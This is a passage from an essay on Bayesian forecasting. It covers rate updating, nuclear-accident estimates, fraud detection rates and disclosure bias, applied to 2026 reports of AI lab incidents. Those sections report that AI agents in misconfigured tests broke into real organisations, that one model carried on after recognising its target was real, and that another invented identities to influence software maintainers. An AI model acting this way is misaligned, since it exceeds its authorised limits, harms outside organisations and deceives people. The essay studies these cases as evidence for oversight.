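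The Poisson part assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of exactly *k* events in *t* years is

P(*k*) = (λ*t*)^*k* × e^(−λ*t*) / *k*!

The forecaster doesn't know λ, and represents that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, which is the expected rate, and its variance is *a*/*b*². The updating rule is simple: add the number of events to *a* and the number of years to *b*. After one event in *t* years, the expected rate changes from *a*/*b* to

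(*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*)

The prior therefore works as if the forecaster had already seen *a* events in *b* years, and *b* measures how firm it is. Here are two forecasters who both expect 0.2 breaches a year, or one every five years:

| Prior | Expected rate at the start | After one breach in one year | After one year without a breach | After one breach in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (*a* = 10, *b* = 50) | 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.2 |
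| Loose (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 2.5) | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

The breach raises the first forecaster's rate by 8% and more than doubles the second's. The difference follows from the formula that applied to Alexander's lab-leak arithmetic, in which the rise is *v*/*m*, the variance divided by the mean. For a gamma distribution this equals 1/*b*, so the breach alone adds 0.02 to the first forecaster's rate and 0.4 to the second's. The year of observation then offsets part of each rise.

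In the last column, both forecasters expected exactly one breach in five years, so observing one doesn't change either estimate. People who start paying attention to a lab when it has a breach tend to mistakenly count one event in a very short time. They should count from when their earlier evidence stopped. For example, someone whose prior includes nothing after 2021 and who learns of a single breach in 2026 has seen one breach in five years.

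The number of years of comparable experience is a better guide to setting *b* than how confident the forecaster feels. There are very few such years for break-ins by AI agents, so *b* should be small unless the forecaster has good reason to count years from other technologies.

Some claims concern occasions instead of years, such as how often managers tell the truth when they have something to hide. Lévêque gives a similar formula for these. If something has happened on *k* of *n* occasions, the probability that it will happen on the next one is

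(*k* + *st*)/(*n* + *s*)

Here *t* is the prior probability and *s* is the strength of the prior, measured in imaginary observations. Lévêque imagines two experts who both put the chance of a radioactive release after a meltdown at 10%, the first with a prior strength of 10 and the second with a strength of 0.5. If they then saw one meltdown with a release, the first would move to 18% and the second to 70%. Experts who agree on a probability can therefore disagree sharply after the next event, which is a good reason to ask them how firmly they hold it.

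When there is almost no record, some people use Laplace's rule of succession, which is the same formula with *t* at one half and *s* at 2. Before any periods have been observed, it gives the event a 50% chance of occurring in the first one. The answer therefore depends heavily on the length of the period. With yearly periods, the chance of a first event within a year is 50%, but with monthly periods it is 92% (12/13). *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability from reference classes or common sense.

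An expected number of events is also different from a probability. In 2011 two French critics of nuclear power, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche, wrote in a newspaper that the probability of a major accident in Europe within thirty years was over 100%. Lévêque explains that their figure of 129% was an expected number of accidents, 1.29, which corresponds to a 72% probability of at least one. The loose forecaster in the table expects 0.43 breaches next year, which means about a 31% chance of at least one.

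### How Fukushima changed the estimated risk of a meltdown

The Fukushima disaster gave statisticians a real case in which to measure how far one event should change a rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list of core meltdowns from 1955 to 2011, including partial ones and those that released no radiation. There were nine before Fukushima. They counted its three damaged reactors as one event, and measured exposure in reactor-years, the number of operating reactors added up over all the years. They then compared the estimated rate with and without Fukushima in four models:

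| Model | Meltdowns per million reactor-years, up to 2010 | Up to 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, data only | 618 | 666 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a gamma prior from engineers' estimates | 407 | 439 | up 8% |
| Rate with a steady time trend | 9.7 | 32 | about 3.3 times as high |
| Moving average that discounts older accidents | 44 | 1,950 | about 44 times as high |

The abstract gives the increase as a factor of ten, which doesn't match these results.

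The constant-rate models produce a small change because Fukushima only raises the number of accidents on the list from nine to ten, an increase of 11%. An extra year of experience with 433 reactors lowers the estimated rate by about 3%.

The time-trend model accounts for when the accidents happened. All nine earlier meltdowns occurred by 1989, when the industry had much less experience, so the model fits a rate that falls by about 11% a year. By 2010 the fitted rate was about one meltdown every 240 years worldwide. An accident in 2011 was therefore very surprising, and including it more than tripled the estimate.

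In the moving-average model, the weight on an accident shrinks by about 19% each year. By 2011, the most recent meltdown before Fukushima, in 1989, counted for only about a hundredth as much as a new one, so Fukushima determined the estimate almost by itself. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents were independent. Reactors stay in service for decades, so a weakness in one year is likely to be there the next. Their later paper, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), used three definitions of an accident and again found a larger increase with this model than with the simpler ones.

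A 44-fold increase is hard to believe as a forecast of the long-run rate. At 1,950 meltdowns per million reactor-years, 433 reactors would have nearly one meltdown a year, but the industry had gone more than twenty years without any before Fukushima. A constant rate is doubtful too. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) used a larger set of nuclear accidents and found that their rate clearly changed around the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and may have stopped falling afterward. If so, extrapolating the decline to 2010 was a mistake, and Fukushima should have been less surprising than the time-trend model implies.

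Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase by pointing to what the accident revealed. In the 1980s, after the plant was built, researchers documented that earthquakes in the area had been followed by waves above 10 metres, but neither the operator nor the regulator acted on this. In their view, the regulator was under the influence of the companies it supervised. Other plants might have out-of-date defences and weak regulators too. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, add that engineers' estimates assume perfect compliance with safety rules.

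This is a good argument, but it is mostly about a mechanism. One disaster showed that a regulator in a rich democracy could fail to make an operator respond to a known danger, and people who had assumed otherwise were right to change their minds sharply. Their estimate of the average number of meltdowns per reactor-year needn't change nearly as much. Forecasters who separate the two claims can update a lot on the first and only a little on the second, without needing a statistical model that combines them.

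The case also shows the danger of firm priors. Lévêque reports that engineers' models predict one meltdown per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, while the observed rate is about one per 1,300. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimated that such models understate the frequency of nuclear events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. When the Fukushima plant was built, the official estimate for an earthquake above magnitude 8 was below 2 in 100,000 per year. Historical research later found that six had struck that coast since 869, which suggests a frequency more than a hundred times higher. A forecaster who trusted the engineers completely would have updated very little after the accident and stayed badly wrong.

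Lévêque suggests a compromise between engineers' estimates and the observed record. He treats the estimates, which date from the 1990s, as equivalent to 1.6 accidents in 25,000 reactor-years, and adds the 11 meltdowns recorded in 14,000 reactor-years. The combined rate is about 320 per million reactor-years, less than half the observed frequency and about five times the engineers' figure. He thinks even this is too high because it ignores safety improvements. His 11 meltdowns count the three Fukushima reactors separately. If Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had done the same, the increase in their simplest model would have been about 30% instead of 8%, so the result depends on whether damage with one cause counts as one event or several.

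### Why an extreme event can shift beliefs for decades

A large update can also be slow to fade. In the gamma–Poisson model, the expected rate after one event returns to its old value when (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*) equals *a*/*b*, which happens when *t* is *b*/*a*, or one divided by the original rate. Someone who expected a breach every five years needs five years with only one breach to get back to that estimate, and someone who expected a disaster once a century needs a hundred years. The wait is the same for firm and loose priors, though the event raises the firm forecaster's estimate less.

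*The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why the US economy stayed weak after the 2008 financial crisis. Output per person in 2014 was still about 12% below its earlier trend, although financial markets had calmed down years before. In the paper's model, people don't know how likely extreme losses are, so they estimate the chances from past data using a smoothed histogram, which doesn't assume any particular shape for the extremes of the distribution.

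The data were yearly changes in the value of productive capital in the United States since 1950. Estimates using data only through 2007 give almost no chance of losses like those of 2008 and 2009. Adding those two years creates a visible bump in the estimated probability of large losses. Kozlowski and colleagues then simulated thirty more years many times, re-estimating the probabilities each time, and found that the bump remained on average.

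Firms in the model now take the risk of another crisis seriously, so they borrow and invest less. Output settles about 11% below its old level. In a version of the model where everyone knows the true probabilities from the start, and so learns nothing from the crisis, the economy recovers.

The effect depends on how surprising the event is. In the model, a shock the size of 2001's, one standard deviation below average, hardly changes beliefs because the data already contain many like it, while one the size of 2009's, five standard deviations below average, changes them a great deal. Ordinary years can't easily reverse this change. Even when Kozlowski and colleagues simulated futures with almost no chance of another crisis, the economic damage over thirty years was nearly the same. Doubling the length of the record and including an invented Great Depression as bad as the 2008 crisis reduced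 the lasting effect only slightly.

These results depend on the assumption that ordinary years carry little information about extreme ones. If people assumed a bell curve, every year would help them estimate its width, and the effect of the crisis would fade sooner. The original assumption is often reasonable for AI labs, because minor incidents are a poor guide to the worst case.

The model also makes the less comfortable assumption that the true probabilities never change, which means nobody can make the system safer after a crisis. Yet Kozlowski and colleagues think the financial system has probably become much safer since 2008, while people worry about it more. Similarly, if a lab rebuilds its defences after a break-in, its old record makes it look more dangerous than it is. A forecaster should then give the old data less weight, provided there is evidence of the repairs beyond the lab's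 own announcement.

The study shows that a lasting change in beliefs can be rational, but it provides weaker evidence that such a change caused the slump. One index based on option prices suggests that investors remained unusually worried about a crash for years, which fits the theory. However, the study acknowledges that the movements of share prices, credit spreads and interest rates fit other explanations equally well.

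### When a calculation is no better than a guess

The 0.7 and 0.1 in the example of the board are guesses. Few AI labs have dismissed their chief executives, and a list drawn from other industries would include many companies with quite different owners. The 87.5% calculated from these numbers is therefore also a guess. The arithmetic doesn't make the inputs more accurate, but it keeps the guesses consistent with one another and lets two people who disagree find out whether they differ over the starting point or over how often strong boards back down.

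A more scientific-looking calculation can have the same weakness. The US nuclear regulator published a best estimate of 45 meltdowns per million reactor-years for two reactors in Virginia, with a range from 6.8 to 130. Lévêque points out that the range came from the judgement of experts the regulator consulted, not from a calculation.

The choice of model can matter more than the data. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque got estimates ranging from 8% to 44-fold from the same ten accidents. When reasonable models give such different results, a forecaster who reports only one has in effect guessed which model is right. The same applies when someone picks the probabilities after the event, already knowing what they want to conclude. One remedy is to ask someone with no stake in the argument to estimate the two likelihoods separately, without mentioning the prior.

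Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the explanations a forecaster has considered, and the right one may not be among them. Lévêque illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. If we know that it contains 30 red balls and 60 white ones, we can calculate the chance of drawing red. If the 60 could be black or white in unknown proportions, we can still calculate after making an assumption. If the urn could contain balls of any colour, including ones nobody has thought of, we can't list the outcomes that need probabilities. In the example of the board, the chief executive might have returned because a government intervened, and a forecaster who hadn't thought of that would give the whole update to the wrong explanation. Keeping some probability for "something else" helps, though the forecaster also has to guess how much to keep.

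If plausible inputs give very different results, the forecaster should report the range. Bizet and Lévêque faced this problem with estimates of the chance of a large radioactive release that differed by a factor of a thousand. They calculated the expected cost of an accident under the best and the worst case, then combined them with a weight that represents how cautious the decision-maker wants to be:

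expected cost = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is a policy choice, not an estimate of which case is true. A government agency that puts the probability of hidden safety problems at a lab between 40% and 75% can use the same approach. It might plan as if the figure were 75%, because being unprepared would be harmful, while admitting that the evidence doesn't favour 75% over 40%.

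## Correcting for how the news came out and for events that are linked

The calculations so far have assumed that the forecaster sees the event itself. But hardly anyone outside a lab sees a breach. People read that someone has reported one, which means that the breach happened, that somebody noticed it, and that somebody told the public. The likelihood ratio should therefore compare how probable the report is if the claim is true and if it is false. Leaving aside false reports,

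P(report | claim) = P(event | claim) × P(report | event and claim)

How likely a lab is to notice and disclose a breach can change the conclusion. In the earlier invented example, a lab has a 20% chance of being careless. A careless lab has a 10% chance of a serious breach in any month, and a careful one has a 2% chance. A breach therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the lab is careless from 20% to 56%. But suppose a careful lab notices and discloses 80% of its breaches, while a careless lab notices and discloses only 20%. The chance of a disclosed breach in any month is then 2% for a careless lab and 1.6% for a careful one, so the ratio falls to 1.25 and a disclosed breach raises the probability only to about 24%. If a careless lab disclosed only 10% of its breaches, a disclosure would be mildly reassuring, lowering the probability to about 14%.

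This correction applies to news that comes from the lab. When a victim notices an intrusion and goes public, the lab's honesty has little effect on whether we hear about it, so the ratio goes back to about 5. KTVU reports that Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, so the public might have learned of it even if OpenAI had kept quiet. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had reached two of the three affected organisations and that neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's own search, those breaches would probably still be secret.

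### When more reports don't mean more incidents

Dividing the number of reported incidents by the share of incidents that people detect and report gives an estimate of how many occurred. Suppose reports rise from 2 in one year to 8 in the next. If people detected and reported 20% of incidents in the first year and 80% in the second, about 10 incidents occurred in each year, so the fourfold rise in reports would not mean a fourfold rise in danger.

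With numbers this small, chance matters too. If there are ten incidents and each has a 20% chance of being reported, there is an 11% chance that none is reported and a 12% chance that four or more are. Reports could therefore jump from zero to four with no change in the danger or the effort to detect it.

It is hard to know what share of incidents come to light, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this share for fraud at large American companies. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of those companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look carefully for old frauds. Journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls)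 were also suspicious of these companies.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but couldn't have deterred them. They then made two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. It follows that

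share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

The share of frauds that normally come to light depended on the kind of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrections of misleading accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that the US financial regulator pursued. The paper's best estimate, which combines the auditors' cases with the corrections, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. So about two frauds in three normally stay hidden.

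In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives the study's main result, that about 10% were committing such fraud in any year (interval 7% to 14%). These are alleged frauds, because the cases settled out of court.

The evidence for equal rates of fraud is fairly good. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had statistically similar rates of exposed misconduct, although there were only 53 securities frauds to compare. The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, is surely too strong, and it makes the estimate of fraud too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of that fraud, the normal detection rate would be about 26% instead of 33%,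 and about 13% of companies would be committing fraud instead of 10%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their 10% a lower bound.

The estimate is less certain than it sounds. The study bases the 0.33 on accounting misconduct but applies it to securities fraud of all kinds. Using the 0.47 it found for securities fraud itself would give about 7%. The estimate has also changed over time. In a draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put detection at one quarter and fraud at one company in seven.

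No one can repeat the calculation for AI labs, because the Hugging Face break-in drew attention to all of them at once and left no comparison group. But here too, much of the apparent surge in incidents that summer seems to have consisted of older ones that people had only just found or admitted. Anthropic's incidents dated from January and April onwards, Google's from May and the Australian one from June, but the public learned of them all between late July and late September.

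### Whether a candid lab ends up looking worse

A lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds will have more known incidents than one that does neither, and it may face more scrutiny as a result. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta describing "fundamental questions" that the disclosure raised about its safeguards. Labs that had kept similar incidents private received no such letter that week.

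A company can also look worse because it disclosed more detail. Anthropic explained what each of its models had done, including that one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real. Meta's statement was "very brief and vague", according to Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources, not Meta's statement, for the claim that Meta's model had also changed the victim's internal systems. A reader who compared only the companies' own statements would find more to hold against Anthropic, partly because Anthropic disclosed more.

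Readers can avoid this unfairness by judging security and candour separately, and adjusting their view of the lab's security for how likely it was to disclose. A lab deserves more credit for candour the more easily it could have stayed silent and the more the disclosure hurt it.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in how the models behaved. It withdrew that description in September, after further analysis led it to conclude that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It added that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. A company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to volunteer this. However, Anthropic had by then agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that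 evaluates AI models, investigate the same incidents. It may have expected the harsher conclusion to come out anyway, so it deserves less credit than it would have without an outside investigation.

The reversal is also a reason to treat any lab's first account as provisional. Anthropic blamed its rush to disclose, and a lab in a hurry will tend to fill gaps in what it knows with the explanation it finds most comfortable.

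### What mandatory reporting would change

If the law required every lab to report serious incidents, a report would depend less on the lab's honesty, and both reports and silence would be better evidence. Suppose that, under such a law, careful and careless labs alike report 90% of their breaches. A report from the invented lab then has the full ratio of 5. A month without a report has a ratio of 0.91/0.982, or about 0.93, and twelve such months have a combined ratio of about 0.4. A quiet year would therefore lower the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 9%. Without such a law, under the earlier figures where the careful lab discloses 80% of its breaches and the careless one 20%, a quiet year has a ratio of 0.95 and lowers the probability only to about 19%.

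The 90% is optimistic, because a lab can report only what it has found. The European Union already requires labs to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all such duties begin when the company learns of an incident, and that finding incidents can be very expensive. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that this search had missed a batch of runs containing a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

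A law that requires labs to report incidents but not to look for them could discourage them from looking. Suppose two labs each have ten incidents. One searches thoroughly and finds eight, while the other barely searches and finds two. If both report what they find, the lab that searched thoroughly looks four times as dangerous, and its rivals learn not to search. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by also requiring labs to keep logs and search them, or by letting outsiders do the searching.

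Outside evaluators are also limited when the lab controls what they may publish. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the speedup. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster.

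Readers can still correct for missing evidence if they know it is missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own conclusions depended on the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a separate, broader arrangement from October, under which six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and METR can publish findings about incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. If METR reports few incidents under those terms, that will be much better evidence that few occurred than the same report from Anthropic would be.

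### Five reports or one

Reports often arrive in clusters, and people tend to treat each one as new evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance and then reads five reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 32, and the probability rises to 89%. If all five repeat one fact, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to 33%.

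Most real clusters fall somewhere in between. The general rule is to ask how probable each report is given both the claim and everything one already knows:

combined ratio = ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 given report 1 × ratio of report 3 given reports 1 and 2, and so on

If the first report has a ratio of 2, and each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.2 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio is about 4.1 and the probability rises to 51%.

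Sometimes several reports describe the same incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with two entries for 6 August 2026: *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). Both appear to describe the same break-in, so counting entries would count it twice. The senator's letter also adds no evidence that Meta's containment failed, because it relies on Meta's disclosure and on news stories.

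Separate incidents can also share a cause, such as faulty software that several companies use. Each incident does its own damage, but the later ones are weaker evidence about the companies than the first. In other cases, the incidents are unrelated but become public together, because one scandal leads other companies to check their records and journalists to ask questions. If a dozen old cases come out in the same month for this reason, their timing is not evidence that incidents are becoming more frequent, but the cases may still be independent evidence about the companies involved.

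### The disclosures that followed the Hugging Face break-in

The disclosures of summer and autumn 2026 involved all of these links.

| Who made it public | What prompted them | When it happened | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July (three incidents) | Its own search, after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face | April onwards | Irregular |
| Meta, 5 August | Disputed | By early August | Irregular |
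| Anthropic, September (a fourth incident) | Gathering transcripts for METR | January | The same contractor |
| Google, 18 September (three companies) | Questions from the Wall Street Journal | May | Irregular |
| Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Unclear; he complained that OpenAI had been slow to disclose it | June | No known link to Irregular |

Accounts differ on when Meta made its disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story on a Thursday and that Meta then confirmed it, but the senator's letter dates Meta's disclosure to the Wednesday. If Meta spoke only because a story was about to appear, its statement is little evidence of candour.

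Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, gave models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they try to break into a mock target and retrieve hidden information. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some were not, and the models attacked real organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledged that internet access had been available unintentionally. OpenAI also disclosed an incident of its own at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

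Some of these incidents may be even more closely linked. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes OpenAI as saying that a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address and that the model attacked the real site. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same kind of coincidence, so both labs may have been using the same badly named exercise.

The first few of these disclosures are nearly enough to establish that Irregular's test environments were badly set up, and later ones add little evidence for that claim. In August The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Irregular had published findings from its investigation without saying how many incidents there had been in total. Anyone who noticed that omission should have expected more cases. Google's case, which came out in September and involved another test run by Irregular according to a source Willison quotes,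 shouldn't have been much of a surprise.

For a claim about how labs supervise dangerous tests, the incident counts as more than one observation, because each lab had its own chance to catch the contractor's mistake. Anthropic conceded that either it or the contractor, Irregular, could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran, or read the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all using Irregular, and for months none of them is known to have noticed the mistake. But they count as fewer than four separate observations, since each lab may have trusted Irregular partly because the others did.

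The Next Web described the episode as a problem with the suppliers of AI evaluations instead of a series of independent failures by models. That explains how the models got online, but not what they did next. With the same kind of misconfiguration, one of Anthropic's models stopped when it realised that its target was real, while others continued. Their behaviour is separate evidence about the models, although a handful of uncontrolled cases can't show which model is safest.

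The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported incidents in which agents had internet access by design, not by accident. According to EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, the institute gave agents this access and then recorded 19 actions it had not authorised. No model escaped from its test environment. The incidents are therefore evidence about whether agents respect limits, and hardly any about whether labs can contain them. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to influence the maintainers of real software. Anthropic's disclosure of 23 October about Mythos 5 and fake identities sounds very similar, so someone who counts both may be counting one episode twice.

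The Australian case is linked to the others mainly through OpenAI, whose agents also broke into Hugging Face. These two incidents happened within weeks of each other, probably under similar safeguards, so they may share a cause and may not be independent evidence about OpenAI's security. The Australian case also adds evidence about the whole industry that the Irregular cases don't, because a contractor's misconfiguration doesn't explain it.

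The disclosures are also evidence about candour, but only if one measures delay from when the lab learned of the incident. Anthropic's January incident took about eight months to become public, longer than Google's or the Australian one, but Anthropic didn't know about it until August. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began searching, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. To compare Google and OpenAI fairly, a forecaster would need to know when each of them found out. Google was prompt if it discovered its breaches in September, but if it knew in May, or found them after Anthropic publicly urged other labs in July to search, it kept quiet until a newspaper asked.

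After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two labs' announcements in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. There were many more announcements by October, but simply adding them up still doesn't establish one.

### When a company withholds the explanation

Sometimes the public knows that an event happened but not why. In early October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News, OpenAI first said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, but it didn't say what the breach was. In the full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three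 safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to be forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

The researchers have given more detail, but they also know only part of the story. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He thinks the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes or summarises all three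 researchers. The Associated Press reports that the researchers say in their joint letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Several explanations fit these facts, and they have quite different implications:

| Possible reason for the firings | What it would imply | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious leak unrelated to safety work | Little about how OpenAI treats critics | A court or outside investigator confirms the leak |
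| A minor breach of the rules | Unequal treatment, if others did the same and kept their jobs | Records of similar cases |
| A dispute over what METR could be told | OpenAI wants more control over what evaluators learn | New limits on staff contact with evaluators |
| The researchers' criticism of the company | OpenAI punishes dissent | Internal messages from the managers who decided |

OpenAI's refusal to explain doesn't help much in distinguishing between these. Employers usually keep the reasons for a dismissal private, whether the reasons are good or bad. OpenAI's claim that there was a worse breach is also weak evidence, because a company with a flimsy case could say the same thing with little risk. So are the researchers' denials, since people who had leaked secrets would probably deny it. Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him is more useful because it is specific, and a witness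 or a recording could contradict it.

When the reason for an event is disputed, a forecaster can average over the explanations. Suppose that before the firings, someone gave a 30% chance to the claim that OpenAI will punish more employees for raising safety concerns. They would raise that to 90% if criticism turned out to be the reason for the firings, and go back to about 30% if it was anything else. If they think there is a 10% chance that criticism was the reason, they should now be at 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%, or 36%. If they think the chance is 30%, they should be at 48%. Readers who jumped to 90% were treating the researchers' account as proven, and those who stayed at 30% were doing the same with OpenAI's.

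The three dismissals also count as one event because they followed a single investigation. The many articles about them mostly repeat the same few statements. California's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up, adds evidence only to the extent that it draws on other cases or on documents the public hasn't seen.

What OpenAI does next may be better evidence. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, while OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. Those predictions conflict, and people can check them without knowing why OpenAI fired anyone.

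The firings may reduce how much the public learns about OpenAI. Employees who think their colleagues were fired for talking to an evaluator will be more careful about what they report, even if they are wrong about the reason. If staff and evaluators report fewer problems at OpenAI after October 2026, that would therefore be poor evidence that the company had become safer.

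## Why people react too much to some events and too little to others

A reader can have the facts right, account for how they became public, and still change their mind by the wrong amount. In experiments where they know the correct answer, psychologists and economists find that people sometimes change their beliefs too much and sometimes too little.

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which students learned that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time when spun, but not which side. They then saw the results of 3 to 33 spins and said how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. That difference is five for both five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33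 spins, so either result should make a student 88% confident. The students were far more confident after five out of five than after 19 out of 33.

Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In the coin problem, the correct update depends equally on how lopsided the sample is and how large it is, but lopsidedness influenced the students' answers more than twice as much. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) found in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* that the distinction also affects trading and prices in laboratory markets. A spectacular breach at an AI lab resembles the five heads if little is known about it. People are likely to underrate a slight excess of missed commitments over several years, which is closer to the 19 out of 33.

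### Weak and strong signals

In most earlier experiments, which mainly used fairly strong evidence, people changed their beliefs too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested a much wider range of evidence strength in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers varied the likelihood ratio of a card from about 1.02 to 20.

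Almost everyone changed their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were, and strong signals as weaker than they were.

The explanation that Augenblick and colleagues propose is that people can easily see which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should count. Because they know their estimate is rough, they shade it towards the strength of a typical piece of news. This inflates weak signals and shrinks strong ones. If *S* is the true strength of a signal, measured as the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength in the model is

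perceived strength = *k* × *S*^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive people are to real differences in strength. Someone who judged every signal perfectly would have *k* and β both equal to 1. The card experiment gave *k* = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Overreaction turns into underreaction where perceived and true strength are equal, at *S* = *k*^(1/(1 − β)), or about 0.59. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time.

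The formula gives these results for someone who starts at 50%:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Probability at the average perceived strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.3% |

People overreact only slightly to any one weak signal, so someone who goes from 50% to 90% because a researcher resigned has made a bigger mistake than this, probably by never asking how often researchers resign from well-run labs. But small errors add up for people who follow the news item by item. Ten independent signals with a ratio of 1.1 should take a person from 50% to 72%, and someone who overreacted to each as in the table would reach 81%. In a draft with the same title, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people who see several signals together pay too little attention to how many there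 are. They also report that participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

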